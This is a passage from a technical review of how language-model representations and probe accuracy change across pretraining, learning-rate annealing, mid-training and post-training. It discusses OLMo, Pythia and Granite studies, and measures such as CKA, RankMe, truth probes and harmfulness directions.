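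*The Path Not Taken* (2025) accounts for bf16 rounding and still finds that far fewer weights stay unchanged after supervised fine-tuning (0.6% to 18.8%) than after reinforcement learning (36% to 92%). This gap may partly reflect the learning rate, which is usually lower in reinforcement learning. A fair test would use the same learning rate and number of steps for both, but this is hard in practice because Miahi and Belilovsky found that their reinforcement learning became unstable at learning rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

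As annealing brings the learning rate close to zero, more weight updates are lost to rounding, so two bf16 checkpoints from the end of a decay will have mostly identical weights whatever the data. A researcher who saw this could wrongly conclude that the late mix had affected only a small part of the network.

### Many changed weights, few changed activations

The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much activations change, because each activation is a sum over thousands of weights. Suppose 4,096 weights each contribute 1 to a total, and training raises or lowers each contribution by 10% at random. Every weight has changed, but the total typically moves by only 6.4, or 0.16%, because most of the changes cancel. If training instead raises every weight by 0.16%, the total moves by about the same amount, though each weight's change is too small to be counted.

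CKA makes such differences look even smaller. When each text is represented by one number, adding independent noise a tenth as large as the signal lowers the score only to 0.99. Shrinking a weight matrix uniformly can also have no effect, if the next operation rescales the matrix's output to a standard size.

The overall direction in which the weights move matters, and PRISM tests how data affects it by mid-training Granite on the same schedule with and without science data. Both runs moved the weights almost the same distance, 0.175 and 0.177, but the cosine similarity between the two changes was only 0.52 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions). The two mid-trained models are therefore about as far from each other as each is from the base model. After the same reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, the model that had seen science data scored 52.86 on a set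 of graduate-level science questions, and the other scored 35.52.

This comparison isolates the mix, but the team didn't repeat a run with the same data in a different order, so some of the angle between the two changes may come from batch order. The repeated anneals of OLMo 2 could be used to check this. The team also didn't compare the activations of the two mid-trained models, which would have shown how the science data changed the representations.

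### Introducing code early or late

Liu and colleagues trained models with the Pythia architecture, from 70 million to 1 billion parameters, on 128 billion tokens. The control used only C4, a collection of web pages. In the other runs, they replaced part of the C4 text with code, mathematics, instructions, question-and-answer text or higher-quality web pages from some point onward. All runs of a given size used the same cosine learning rate schedule, which fell from 3 × 10⁻⁴ almost to zero. They then fine-tuned every model on small datasets and averaged the results over five seeds.

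Mid-training mixes helped almost only when they matched the later task. In the 1-billion-parameter model, adding 20% code lowered the loss after fine-tuning on Python from 2.174 to 1.888. Adding 12% mathematics lowered the loss on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851 and also reduced forgetting of web text. The schedule was the same, so these gains come from the data.

Liu and colleagues also varied when code entered training and its share of the mix. When code entered at about 12 billion tokens, a mix of 80% code gave the lowest loss on code, but when it entered at 105 billion, 80% did much worse than 10%. They suggest that models become less plastic as training proceeds, so a large share of new data can't make up for a late start.

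This experiment can't rule out the learning rate as a partial explanation. By 105 billion tokens, the cosine schedule has lowered the learning rate to about a tenth of its peak, and only around 1% of the run's summed learning rate remains, compared with about 90% at 12 billion. Code introduced late therefore updates the weights far less in total, whatever its share of the mix. Liu and colleagues' derivation multiplies each update by a factor that never rises during training, which could describe a falling learning rate as well as a loss of plasticity. But small updates don't explain why 80% code did worse than 10% at the late start. Runs with a constant learning rate would help separate the effect of the learning rate from a loss of plasticity.

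PRISM's test of timing had the opposite result. Runwal and colleagues mid-trained a 3-billion-parameter Granite model from three points in its pretraining. Starting after the long-context stage gave 77.44 on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 65.88 and 61.70 from the two earlier points. Each run used the same mid-training recipe, so the learning rate was no lower for later starts. But the later starting points had more pretraining, as the team acknowledges, so the result doesn't show that models stay equally plastic.

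### Less change left for fine-tuning

Liu and colleagues used CKA to compare the layers of the control and the code-trained model, each before and after fine-tuning on Python, with programming problems as input. In the 70-million-parameter model, fine-tuning changed the last layer less if the model had already trained on the code mix. The two fine-tuned models were similar to each other. The team found the same pattern at 160 and 410 million parameters, and a weaker one with web text as input.

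The simplest interpretation is that training on the code mix had already made part of the change that fine-tuning would otherwise make. If so, a probe fitted to the last layer of the code-trained model might carry over better to its fine-tuned version, but only if the later task resembled the mix. CKA can't show whether any one direction stayed the same.

### How far this applies to annealing

The 70-million-weight result is weak evidence about large models, both because the model is small and because fine-tuning on Python badly damaged its general abilities. Liu and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 1 × 10⁻³, over three times the model's pretraining peak. Its loss on web text afterwards was 6.15, compared with 4.12 after fine-tuning on general instructions. The 1-billion-weight model needed a rate of only 9 × 10⁻⁵, but the CKA comparisons include no model larger than 410 million weights.

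By default, the code mix ran from about a tenth of the way through training to the end, so it wasn't really a late mix. The comparison shows that the data can change how much the last layer moves during fine-tuning, but not that a few billion tokens of code at the end of an anneal would do the same.

PRISM used realistically sized models and a short final phase, but the models had already been through whatever decay their developers used. If that decay made them sharper, as it did SmolLM3, the same updates could change their activations more than they would change those of a model from the stable phase. But PRISM's updates were small. OLMo 3 7B began mid-training at about four times PRISM's peak learning rate, and the sum of its learning rates over that stage is roughly seven times PRISM's. PRISM's CKA scores could therefore overstate or understate the change in a model like OLMo 3.

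A control run would make PRISM's design much more informative. Researchers could mid-train Granite-3.3 on ordinary web text with the same schedule and number of tokens, then measure CKA on mathematics problems again. If the last layer's CKA still fell to about 0.63, the renewed training would explain the shift, but if it stayed near 0.9, most of the shift would come from the new mix.

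## The dimensionality of representations in OLMo 2 and Pythia

CKA compares two checkpoints. To follow a whole training run, researchers can instead measure how many directions the activations fill at each checkpoint. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo 2 and Pythia. That number fell, rose and fell again during pretraining, while the loss fell almost steadily. The learning rate was falling for nearly the whole of these runs, so its decline alone doesn't show that annealing caused the last phase, which the paper calls compression.

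### How many directions the activations fill

Li and colleagues ran each checkpoint on 15,000 web passages of up to 512 tokens and recorded the last layer's vector for the last token of each passage. They calculated the covariance matrix of these vectors, which measures how much each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the activations along its direction. The list of eigenvalues from largest to smallest is the covariance spectrum.

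If pᵢ is the share of the total variance along direction i, then

RankMe = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The negative of the sum is the entropy of the shares. Four equal shares of 0.25 give a RankMe of exactly 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give an entropy of 0.94 and a RankMe of about 2.56. The activations still vary in four directions, but most of the variance is in one of them.

The second measure, α-ReQ, describes how fast the eigenvalues fall off. Li and colleagues fit a power law in which the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to i^(−α). With four directions and α = 1, the shares are 0.48, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.12, and RankMe is 3.46. With α = 2, the first share rises to 0.70 and RankMe drops to 2.43. A higher α-ReQ usually goes with a lower RankMe.

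Both measures, like CKA, stay the same if training rotates all the activations, so a concept's direction can change while RankMe stays steady.

### Collapse, expansion and compression

The first phase coincides with the learning rate warm-up. Activations collapse onto a few directions, and the model's text is repetitive. Given a sentence about a map on a wooden table, OLMo 2 7B at step 1,000 repeatedly wrote that the table was large. In the second phase, which Li and colleagues call "entropy-seeking", the activations spread out again and RankMe grows two- to threefold. In the third, "compression-seeking", the variance concentrates further in the leading directions and RankMe falls.

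The team found this sequence in Pythia models from 160 million to 12 billion parameters and in OLMo 2 1B and 7B. It also appeared in the middle layers and persisted when they changed the number of passages, their length or the dataset.

Pythia trained on the same kind of text throughout, so compression doesn't require a late data mix. The OLMo 2 results provide little evidence about how such a mix affects compression. Li and colleagues say they used checkpoints from the run of about 4 trillion tokens, and the latest one they name, from step 920,000, is from the first stage, before the switch to Dolmino and the linear anneal to zero.

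### Memorisation and question answering

The team compared Pythia's predictions with those of a much simpler ∞-gram model to find out what the models were learning in each phase. The ∞-gram model finds the longest run of preceding tokens that also occurs in the training data, then predicts the next token from the tokens that followed that run. The memorisation score is the rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the answers in TriviaQA, a set of factual questions. About 72% of the matching runs were four tokens or shorter, so the score mostly measures how closely Pythia follows short-range statistics.

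In Pythia models with 1 to 12 billion weights, this score rose during expansion, peaked near its end, and then levelled off or fell slightly. Accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved in both phases. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed low for longer, then rose sharply around when memorisation levelled off, so most of the gain came during compression.

Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns short phrases during expansion and longer-range dependencies during compression. TriviaQA is an imperfect test of the claim about compression, because its questions are about specific facts, some of them rare, and a model might simply need more training to learn those.

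Across checkpoints, SciQ accuracy was higher when RankMe was lower, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.89 in five Pythia models and −0.62 in OLMo 2 1B. But accuracy mostly rises over a run, so anything else that mostly rises or falls will correlate with it. The very small p-values that Li and colleagues report also overstate the evidence, because successive checkpoints from one run aren't independent samples. They describe their findings as "primarily correlational".

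### Removing the leading directions

Compression concentrates variance in the leading directions, so those directions might matter most. The team tested this by deleting parts of the final representation and remeasuring SciQ accuracy.

| Model | Unchanged | Without the top 10 directions | With only the top 10 | With only the top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.838 | 0.849 | 0.225 | 0.318 |
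| Pythia 6.9B | 0.896 | 0.893 | 0.202 | 0.327 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.953 | 0.943 | 0.199 | 0.326 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.970 | 0.966 | 0.155 | 0.308 |

With only its ten highest-variance directions, OLMo 2 7B scored below 0.25 on SciQ, the score expected from guessing among four options. Removing those ten directions barely changed its score.

The comparison is uneven because one version of OLMo 2 7B loses 10 of its 4,096 directions and the other loses 4,086. Keeping ten random directions would show whether the leading ones are any worse than others. Even without that test, the removal result shows that the model barely needed the directions with the most variance for this task, so a measure that depends mainly on them, such as CKA, could miss changes that affect the answers.

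It also means that a fall in RankMe doesn't show whether a model has lost information. The four texts from the CKA example have activations (6, 1), (6, −1), (−6, 1) and (−6, −1), where the second number separates true from false, and their RankMe is 1.13. If training doubles the first number, RankMe falls to 1.04, but a probe can still tell true from false perfectly. Setting the second number to zero instead lowers RankMe to 1.00 and erases the truth information.

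### When compression starts

In both model families, the learning rate begins to fall as soon as the warm-up ends. The whole expansion phase therefore takes place during decay, and compression starts well after decay begins. Li and colleagues list OLMo 2's schedule as linear, while Walsh and colleagues describe a cosine schedule for this stage. The order of events is the same under either schedule.

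That doesn't rule out an effect of the learning rate. Under Pythia's cosine schedule, the rate is still 87% of its peak a quarter of the way through the run, so compression could begin once the rate drops below some level. The paper plots OLMo 2 7B's learning rate alongside its loss, but it doesn't give step numbers for the phases marked on its graphs or test whether the phase boundaries follow the learning rate.

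Late in OLMo 2 7B's pretraining, further phases of expansion and compression appeared. RankMe rose again even though the learning rate only fell during this time, so a lower rate doesn't always mean fewer dimensions. Li and colleagues think additional phases may emerge with more training. When they fine-tuned intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, they noted that RankMe was higher in base models with more pretraining, which a falling learning rate also doesn't explain.

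Fine-tuning gives another reason for doubt. The team tracked RankMe in Tülu 3.1, an assistant that Ai2 built from Llama 3.1 8B in three stages. RankMe rose during training on example answers and then on pairs of better and worse answers, but fell during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The paper lists the same type of learning rate schedule for all three stages, a warm-up followed by linear decay. The change of direction is therefore more likely due to differences in the data and training objective than to the schedule.

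A warmup-stable-decay (WSD) run would better distinguish the two possibilities. SmolLM3's learning rate stayed constant for about 10 trillion tokens, so if RankMe rose and then fell within that period, compression would have occurred without learning rate decay.

### A toy model with the same phases

Li and colleagues also reproduced the three phases in a model simple enough to analyse. One matrix turns each input into a short feature vector, and a second turns that vector into a score for each class, with classes standing in for tokens. Gradient descent trains both matrices on cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. The phases appear without a learning rate schedule.

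First, the features for the most frequent classes separate, and the main directions of the two matrices line up. The features then spread out as the model becomes more confident about those classes, which raises the effective rank. Finally, the rare classes begin to separate. The model has fewer feature dimensions than classes, so it reuses existing directions for the rare ones. More of the new information goes into the dominant direction, and the effective rank falls.

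The team's analysis explains part of this. If sᵢ is the strength of the features along direction i, then

rate of change of sᵢ = η × gᵢ × sᵢ

where η is the learning rate and gᵢ depends on the remaining prediction errors. Strong directions therefore grow by larger amounts than weak ones. That isn't enough for compression, because RankMe stays the same if every direction grows by the same percentage. The errors also have to favour the dominant direction. Suppose two directions have strengths of 2 and 1, which gives variances of 4 and 1 and a RankMe of 1.65. If the first grows by 50% and the second by 20%, RankMe falls to 1.49 although both have become stronger.

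Compression disappeared when the team made all classes equally frequent, gave the features about as many dimensions as there were classes, or replaced cross-entropy with squared error. Language models meet all the conditions for compression, since they are trained with cross-entropy, some tokens are far more common than others, and OLMo 2 7B has only 4,096 dimensions for a much larger vocabulary.

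In these equations the learning rate sets only the speed of learning, so decaying it would take the toy model through the same phases more slowly and delay compression. The analysis assumes that the features are a linear function of the input, that learning about one input doesn't affect the others, and that sampling batches adds no noise. The toy model shows that compression can happen without annealing. It can't show whether less noisy updates change the dimensionality of a real model's representations, because it leaves out the noise that decay removes in the river-valley account.

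### Changing only the final learning rate

*Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* reports a direct test using OLMo-style models of six sizes, from 4 to 75 million weights outside the embeddings, trained on 8 billion tokens of the Pile. At each size, the researchers compared cosine schedules that ended at zero, 1% or 10% of the peak learning rate. They kept the data, batch size and weight decay the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of the final learning rate.

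The team measured the effective rank of the last layer's activations and of the unembedding matrix, which produces the token scores. Their formula uses singular values, which correspond to the square roots of the variances in RankMe. Variance shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 would give an effective rank of 3.58 by this formula and 2.56 by RankMe's, so only the direction of a change can be compared between the two studies.

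| Measure | Effect of ending at a higher learning rate |
|---|---|
| Loss | Higher |
| Effective rank of the unembedding matrix | Similar at 0 and 1%, higher at 10% |
| Cosine similarity between unembedding vectors | Lower |
| Isotropy (evenness) of the unembedding matrix | No consistent trend |
| Effective rank of last-layer activations | Lower |
| Cosine similarity between last-layer activations | No consistent trend |

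Models whose learning rate fell furthest had lower effective rank in the unembedding, although the team describes the differences as minimal. One of the paper's headings is easy to misread because it links "high learning rate annealing" to high effective rank, using "high" to refer to the final learning rate.

Weight decay may contribute to this. In separate runs, stronger weight decay raised the effective rank of the unembedding matrix. The amount that weight decay shrinks the weights at each step depends on the learning rate. For the model with 28 million weights, given its training settings, weight decay alone would shrink a weight by about 62% over the last tenth of the run if the learning rate ended at 10% of its peak, but by 7% if it ended at zero.

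In these models, the activations changed the opposite way. Their effective rank was higher, meaning they were less compressed, when annealing took the learning rate all the way to zero. If noisy updates had been spreading the activations over extra directions, removing the noise should have lowered the rank.

This evidence is also limited, because the runs were short and the largest model had a hundredth as many weights as OLMo 2 7B. The peak learning rates were 18 to 50 times OLMo 2 7B's, which is normal for models this small, but even 10% of the peak was higher than OLMo 2 7B's peak. The researchers measured only the finished models, so the results don't show when in training the differences arose. Across all 108 models in the study, the effective rank of the activations varied little and had almost no correlation with loss once the researchers controlled for training settings.

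*MobileLLM-R1* (2025), a study of reasoning models with under a billion weights, suggests the opposite. It compared runs with different peak learning rates, each decaying linearly to a tenth of its peak. Higher rates gave a higher RankMe. Scores on MMLU were about the same after pretraining, but the models with higher rates did better after mid-training. Because the learning rates differed throughout training, the result could come from the early part of training and is weak evidence about the effect of decay.

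Architecture can also matter. Pythia 14M's loss rises near the end of training, and the effective rank of its unembedding matrix drops abruptly at the same time. The paper that reports the controlled test also describes an OLMo-style model trained with the same configuration but without Pythia's parallel attention and feed-forward layers. That model showed neither the drop in rank nor the rise in loss, so the schedule and data alone were not enough to produce the late collapse.

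This evidence does not justify calling annealing a cause of compression. In the one experiment that changed only the end of the schedule, annealing slightly raised the dimensionality of activations, and in OLMo 2 7B the dimensionality rose again while the learning rate was still falling. Researchers could repeat the test on much larger models without training anything, by comparing the final versions of Pythia 6.9B and 12B with the preliminary ones, whose learning rate decayed to zero. If annealing compresses activations at that scale, the preliminary models should have the lower RankMe.

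## Truth probes across the training stages of OLMo 3

Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, measured how well a probe could tell true statements from false ones at successive checkpoints of OLMo 3. The probe's error fell throughout pretraining, then fell by roughly another 30% over mid-training and long-context extension, although those stages used only a few percent as many tokens as pretraining.

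### The truth dataset and the probe

Wu and Wei wanted to predict how good a safety probe would be from the size of the model and the number of labelled examples. They needed tasks on which probes improved gradually to do this, so they built their own.

Their truth dataset consists of minimal pairs, statements that differ only in the part that makes them true or false. For example, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the false version replaces the army with the United States Marine Corps. The facts come from Wikidata5M, a large database, and cover 37 relations such as birthplace, citizenship and political party. Each false answer is the true answer for some other subject, so a probe gains little by learning which answers sound wrong. The team also dropped facts whose subject and answer shared a word, and sampled both famous and obscure subjects.

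The 36,000 test statements use relations that the probe never saw in training. For example, a probe fitted to birthplaces and record labels has to work on marriages, which requires a fairly general truth direction. One test relation, given names, is too easy because the right answer often resembles the full name, so a classifier without any factual knowledge can reach an AUROC of 0.85 on it. This makes every checkpoint look better, so it affects the level of the error more than the changes between stages.

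To fit the probe, Wu and Wei presented each statement as a user's message in a chat template and took the residual stream at the last token, just before the model would begin its reply. The probe is a logistic regression on one layer, chosen from five depths. They trained it on up to a million labelled statements and repeated this with three different draws. They fitted a new probe at every checkpoint, so the results don't show whether a probe from an earlier checkpoint would still work at a later one.

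### Probe error by stage

These are the errors with a million labels. The early checkpoints come from step 10,000 of the 7B run and step 15,000 of the 32B run.

| OLMo 3 checkpoint | Probe error, 7B | Probe error, 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | 0.286 | 0.177 |
| End of pretraining (stage 1) | 0.151 | 0.103 |
| End of mid-training (stage 2) | 0.105 | Not measured |
| Released base model (after stage 3) | 0.111 | 0.072 |
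| Final post-trained model | 0.096 | 0.062 |

Mid-training cut the 7B model's error by 30%. The error then rose slightly during the long-context stage, leaving it 26% lower in the released model than at the end of pretraining. This rise may be noise, since three draws of the labels can't show whether a second training run would repeat it. For the 32B model, mid-training and the long-context stage together cut the error by 30%.

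After mid-training on 100 billion tokens, the 7B model's error almost matched that of the 32B model at the end of pretraining (0.105 against 0.103). Mid-training reduced the error about as much as making the model more than four times larger.

Extra training alone can't plausibly explain a drop of this size. Between step 10,000 and the end of pretraining, the 7B model saw about 141 times as many tokens, and its error fell by 47%. If the error followed a power law between those two points, it was proportional to

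tokens^(−0.13)

At that rate, another 100 billion tokens would have lowered the error by about 0.2%, and reaching 0.105 would have taken roughly 17 times as many tokens as all of pretraining. The same calculation for the 32B model gives a factor of 12. A trend line from two checkpoints is crude, but the 0.2% estimate could be many times too low and still be far below 30%.

### What could have lowered the error

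Ai2 changed the learning rate, the data and the context length between the end of pretraining and the released base model. For the 32B model, it also averaged several sets of weights. Wu and Wei report results for the checkpoints in a short appendix and do not control for these changes.

The 7B model's error had already fallen at the extra checkpoint, before Ai2 extended its context. Its mid-trained weights come from a single run, so a drop of about 30% can occur without longer context or merging. Either could still have contributed to the 32B result. Researchers could measure the effect of merging by probing the separate runs and the model Ai2 made by averaging them. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) already uses unmerged checkpoints from OLMo 2 7B and 13B to follow social bias through mid-training.

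The remaining possible causes are the learning rate and the data. Annealing may have removed noise that obscured the truth direction, although in the river-valley account most of that noise had gone before mid-training began, because pretraining had already lowered the 7B model's learning rate to a tenth of its peak. Annealing would have removed more noise from a checkpoint taken during a constant-rate phase. The renewed rise in the learning rate could also have let the model reorganise in ways that the end of pretraining did not allow.

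The new data offer a simpler explanation, which is that the model learned more facts. Suppose it has learned enough to judge a share k of the statements. The probe scores those correctly and gives all the others the same middling score. It can then misjudge a random pair of one true and one false statement only if the model can judge neither, and in that case it is wrong half the time:

probe error = (1 − k)² / 2

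The error is 0.151 when k is 45% and 0.106 when k is 54%, so in this toy model, learning another nine percent of the facts would account for almost the whole drop during mid-training. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) reports that OLMo 3's accuracy on knowledge questions rose from 0.283 at an early pretraining checkpoint to 0.585 at the end of the long-context stage. This rise shows that the model learned many facts, but not when it learned them, because the span includes most of pretraining.

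Instruction data could also help without adding any facts. The probe reads a single token at the end of a user's message. A model trained to answer questions may encode its assessment of a statement at that token, just before it replies, whereas a model trained mostly on web pages would be less likely to. Ai2 left the special chat markers out of the mid-training data, so the model would have been trained to answer messages, but not in the exact format of the probe's inputs. Late training might also make the truth directions for different relations more alike, which would help a probe tested on new relations.

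Researchers could separate some of these explanations by scoring the probes only on facts that the model already answered correctly at the end of pretraining. If the error on those facts still fell by 30%, newly learned facts couldn't be the reason. To isolate the effect of the learning rate, they could repeat the mid-training schedule on the pretraining mix and fit the probes again.

### Post-training and the number of labels

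Post-training lowered the error by a further 14% at both model sizes when the probe had a million labels. The reduction was larger with 1,000 labels, where the 7B model's error fell from 0.21 to between 0.14 and 0.16, depending on the post-training stage, and the 32B model's fell from 0.15 to between 0.10 and 0.11.

Wu and Wei's formula for the effect of labels helps explain the difference. In its simplest form it is

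error = floor + (0.5 − floor) × D₀ / (D + D₀)

where D is the number of labels, the floor is the error with unlimited labels, and D₀ is the number of labels that takes the probe halfway from chance to the floor. Take a floor of 0.10. If D₀ is 1,000, a probe with 1,000 labels has an error of 0.30. If further training lowers D₀ to 250 and leaves the floor alone, the error drops to 0.18. With a million labels, the error is about 0.10 in both cases. (The last-token probe improves more gradually than this, so the team adds a constant for it.)

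A large gain at 1,000 labels and a small one at a million therefore suggest that post-training mainly made truth easier to find. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models show the same pattern more clearly. For a given model size, the fitted D₀ was about 18 times smaller after instruction tuning. Practice with the chat template may be part of the reason, since nearly all of OLMo 3's gain with a million labels appeared by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the model first trains on full chat examples.

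The effect isn't universal. Two newer post-trained Qwen models with 27 billion weights had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 that Wu and Wei's formula predicts for a base model of that size. This comparison is weaker evidence than the OLMo comparisons because it uses a fitted line instead of the actual base models.

### Why many probe curves show no late change

The same results look less striking as AUROC, which rose from 0.849 to 0.895 during the 7B model's mid-training. A rise from 0.990 to 0.993 would cut error by about the same proportion (30%), but it would look flat on most graphs. Wu and Wei therefore plot error on a logarithmic scale.

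Some datasets leave probes no room to improve. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), four kinds of probe reached an AUROC of 1.0 on simple statements about animals in Llama-3.1-8B, but scored between 0.50 and 0.58 when the network's weights were random. This is good evidence that training creates the truth direction, but a probe already at 1.0 can't show any later improvement. Wu and Wei found similar ceilings in public safety datasets. On seven of the 14 they compared most closely, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.90 or more with only 32 labels, partly because individual words were enough to predict the answers.

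Coverage matters too. A study that stops at the end of pretraining can't detect a change in mid-training, however sensitive its probe.

### Measuring how much noise a probe tolerates

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, proposes a way to follow a representation after accuracy has levelled off. The test is to add random noise to the activations and find how much it takes to break the probe. For each layer, the critical noise is

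σ* = the smallest σ at which the probe's accuracy falls below 0.6

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number, chosen from a fixed list. A layer with a low σ* is fragile. In the earlier truth example, the true and false averages were (3, 2) and (1, 2), so they differed by 2 in the first number. Noise of 0.1 would rarely push an activation to the wrong side, while noise of 3 often would.

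Reblitz-Richardson applied this to pairs such as "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman" in the first 36,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B. Accuracy averaged over layers reached 0.94 by step 4,000 and was only 0.95 at the end. Over the same period, average critical noise fell from 18.3 to 4.7, and early layers became much more fragile than late ones.

Most of that change came from the size of the activations. If training doubles every number in the truth example, the averages become (6, 4) and (2, 4), and the probe tolerates twice as much noise even though the model represents nothing new. When Reblitz-Richardson rescaled each layer's activations to a standard size, average critical noise only rose from 13.8 to 15.0. Rescaling also reduced the late layers' advantage at step 36,000 from about sevenfold to about twofold, and differences in the shape of the activations could account for the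 remaining advantage.

In OLMo 3 7B, average critical noise rose from 2.9 in the untrained model to 5.3 at step 353,000 and 6.2 at the end of pretraining. These figures are not rescaled, so they may also reflect activation size. The fragility measurements in both models cover only first-stage checkpoints, so they give no evidence about mid-training. Extending them into mid-training would require rescaled measurements, because the jump in learning rate and the accompanying weight decay could change activation size.

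One experiment does isolate the effect of data. Starting from the OLMo 2 1B checkpoint at step 1,000, Reblitz-Richardson fine-tuned three copies with the same settings on different texts: moral tales, repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and a general corpus taken from Darwin. Probe accuracy at the best layer was 0.74 or 0.75 for all three. After rescaling, critical noise was 1.37 for the model trained on repeated statements, and 1.75 and 1.87 for the others. Data can thus change how robustly a property is encoded without changing probe accuracy. The effect is uncertain, though, because the 95% interval for the gap between the moral tales and the repeated statements runs from 0.01 to 0.91. Briefly fine-tuning such an early checkpoint is also very different from training on a late data mix.

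A flat curve can mean that the model learned the property early. Reblitz-Richardson also used sentences whose moral meaning depends on context, such as lying to parents "to protect" or "to humiliate" a brother. A probe trained on three types of sentence and tested on a fourth reached an accuracy of 0.83 by step 36,000 and 0.85 at the final checkpoint, a very small gain given the room to improve. The curve may look different for facts about obscure people because a model can keep learning such facts until training ends.

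### What a probe reads and what the model answers

A probe can become more accurate without the model's answers improving at the same time. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compares the two using questions that require no stored facts. Each prompt assigns tasks to several named entities, adds distracting text, and then asks for one entity's task. A probe predicts the right task from the residual stream at the end of the question.

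In one set of 400 trials on Pythia 1.4B, with six assignments per prompt, the model's errors fell only from 330 at step 1,000 to 272 at the end of training, but the probe's success on those errors changed a lot.

| Pythia 1.4B step | Model errors out of 400 | Errors on which the probe was right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 330 | 75 (23%) |
| 8,000 | 321 | 74 (23%) |
| 32,000 | 306 | 156 (51%) |
| 143,000 | 272 | 225 (83%) |

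Pythia has no late data mix, so new kinds of text can't explain the rise. The learning rate was still about 89% of its peak at step 32,000, and most of its decay came afterwards, but the model also saw more than three times as much text after that step as it had before. The team chose the probe's layer separately at each checkpoint, which adds some uncertainty to the comparison.

Ravulapalli and Chadha show that a model's output scores can reveal the right answer even when the model picks the wrong one, so an error doesn't prove that information in the activations was lost on the way to the output. Suppose a model always gives option A a score of 0, and gives option B a score of −2 when A is correct and −1 when B is correct. The model always picks A, but B's score reveals the right answer. To test for such a loss, they fitted one classifier to the final activations and another to the model's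 scores for the candidate tasks. On errors at the last Pythia checkpoint, the classifier fitted to the activations did not do detectably better. This is weak evidence either way, since both classifiers had few training examples and were right on less than a fifth of those errors, which used an unfamiliar prompt format.

Steering gave a clearer result. At each checkpoint, whenever the probe's choice of task differed from the model's answer, the team pushed the activations towards the probe's choice. This lowered overall accuracy slightly at step 8,000, from 25.5% to 23.8%, but raised it from 32.3% to 75.3% at the end of training. Steering could already change the model's answers at step 8,000. Pushing towards the known correct task fixed 239 of 298 errors, while pushing towards the probe's choice fixed only 56. Much of the later improvement therefore probably came from a more accurate probe.

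The study also reports rising probe accuracy in OLMo 2 1B and 13B. The public release doesn't include the code for these results, so outsiders can't check how the team built the trials or chose the layers. Ravulapalli and Chadha themselves say the OLMo figures don't yet establish a reproducible result across model families. The 7B series stops at 34 billion tokens, long before mid-training.

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found an even wider gap in OLMo 3 32B. They gave the model nine numbered sentences, added a vector to its activations on one of them, and asked which sentence had been altered. They also trained a probe at layer 24 to identify the altered sentence. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance (11.1%). In the released base model, the probe was right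 99.1% of the time and the model's answers 89.6%.

The probe's accuracy was close to its ceiling within the first fraction of a percent of training, so it could hardly show a late change even if the model's handling of the altered sentence changed completely. With untrained weights, the probe was already right 37.2% of the time, which suggests that the architecture alone carries some trace of the added vector forward. The model's answers improved between two checkpoints separated by nearly all of pretraining and both later stages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from mid-training.

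The size of the gap also depends heavily on the setting. In the main setting, which Rubin and colleagues chose after looking at many results, they added the vector at layer 0 with four times the length of a typical activation. When they added a vector of the same relative strength at layer 6 of the released model, the probe's accuracy was 83.1% and the model's was 37.7%.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much OLMo 3's explanations of its own answers help predict how it will answer related questions. This measure stayed flat or fell between the end of pretraining and the released base model, while Wu and Wei's truth probes improved by about 30%. It rose only during post-training.

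## Harmfulness and persona directions in OLMo 3

Wu and Wei's results don't show whether the truth direction itself changed during training. Two studies of OLMo 3 7B compare directions across checkpoints and test whether a direction from one checkpoint still works at another. *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo* (Pace, Maruyama and Pacchiardi, 2026) follows seven kinds of harmful request, and *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) follows character traits such as malice and flattery. In both studies, much of the structure forms early, but directions from the earliest checkpoints have little useful effect on the finished assistant.

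### Harmful prompts and their wording

Pace and colleagues used 39 checkpoints, from the untrained weights to the final assistant. Their harmful prompts came from BeaverTails, a dataset sorted by type of harm, and covered discrimination, drug abuse, financial crime, hate speech, non-violent crime, privacy violation and violence. Their harmless prompts came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. At each checkpoint, they computed the harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, with 1,000 prompts per category.

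The analysis uses layer 15 throughout because it gave the highest AUROC in the final assistant. This choice may favour late checkpoints, since an earlier checkpoint could represent harm best at another layer.

On new prompts from the same two datasets, AUROC was already about 0.9 with random weights. Even an untrained network turns each word into a fixed vector, so prompts that share words get similar activations. If harmful prompts often contain "steal" and harmless ones often contain "recipe", a direction can separate them even though the network has learned nothing about harm. Reblitz-Richardson devised the noise-tolerance test for scores like this one that start near their maximum.

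To test this explanation, the team had a language model paraphrase the test prompts. AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 in some categories. For violence and privacy, it stayed near 1 even with random weights, so the paraphrases still contained some cue.

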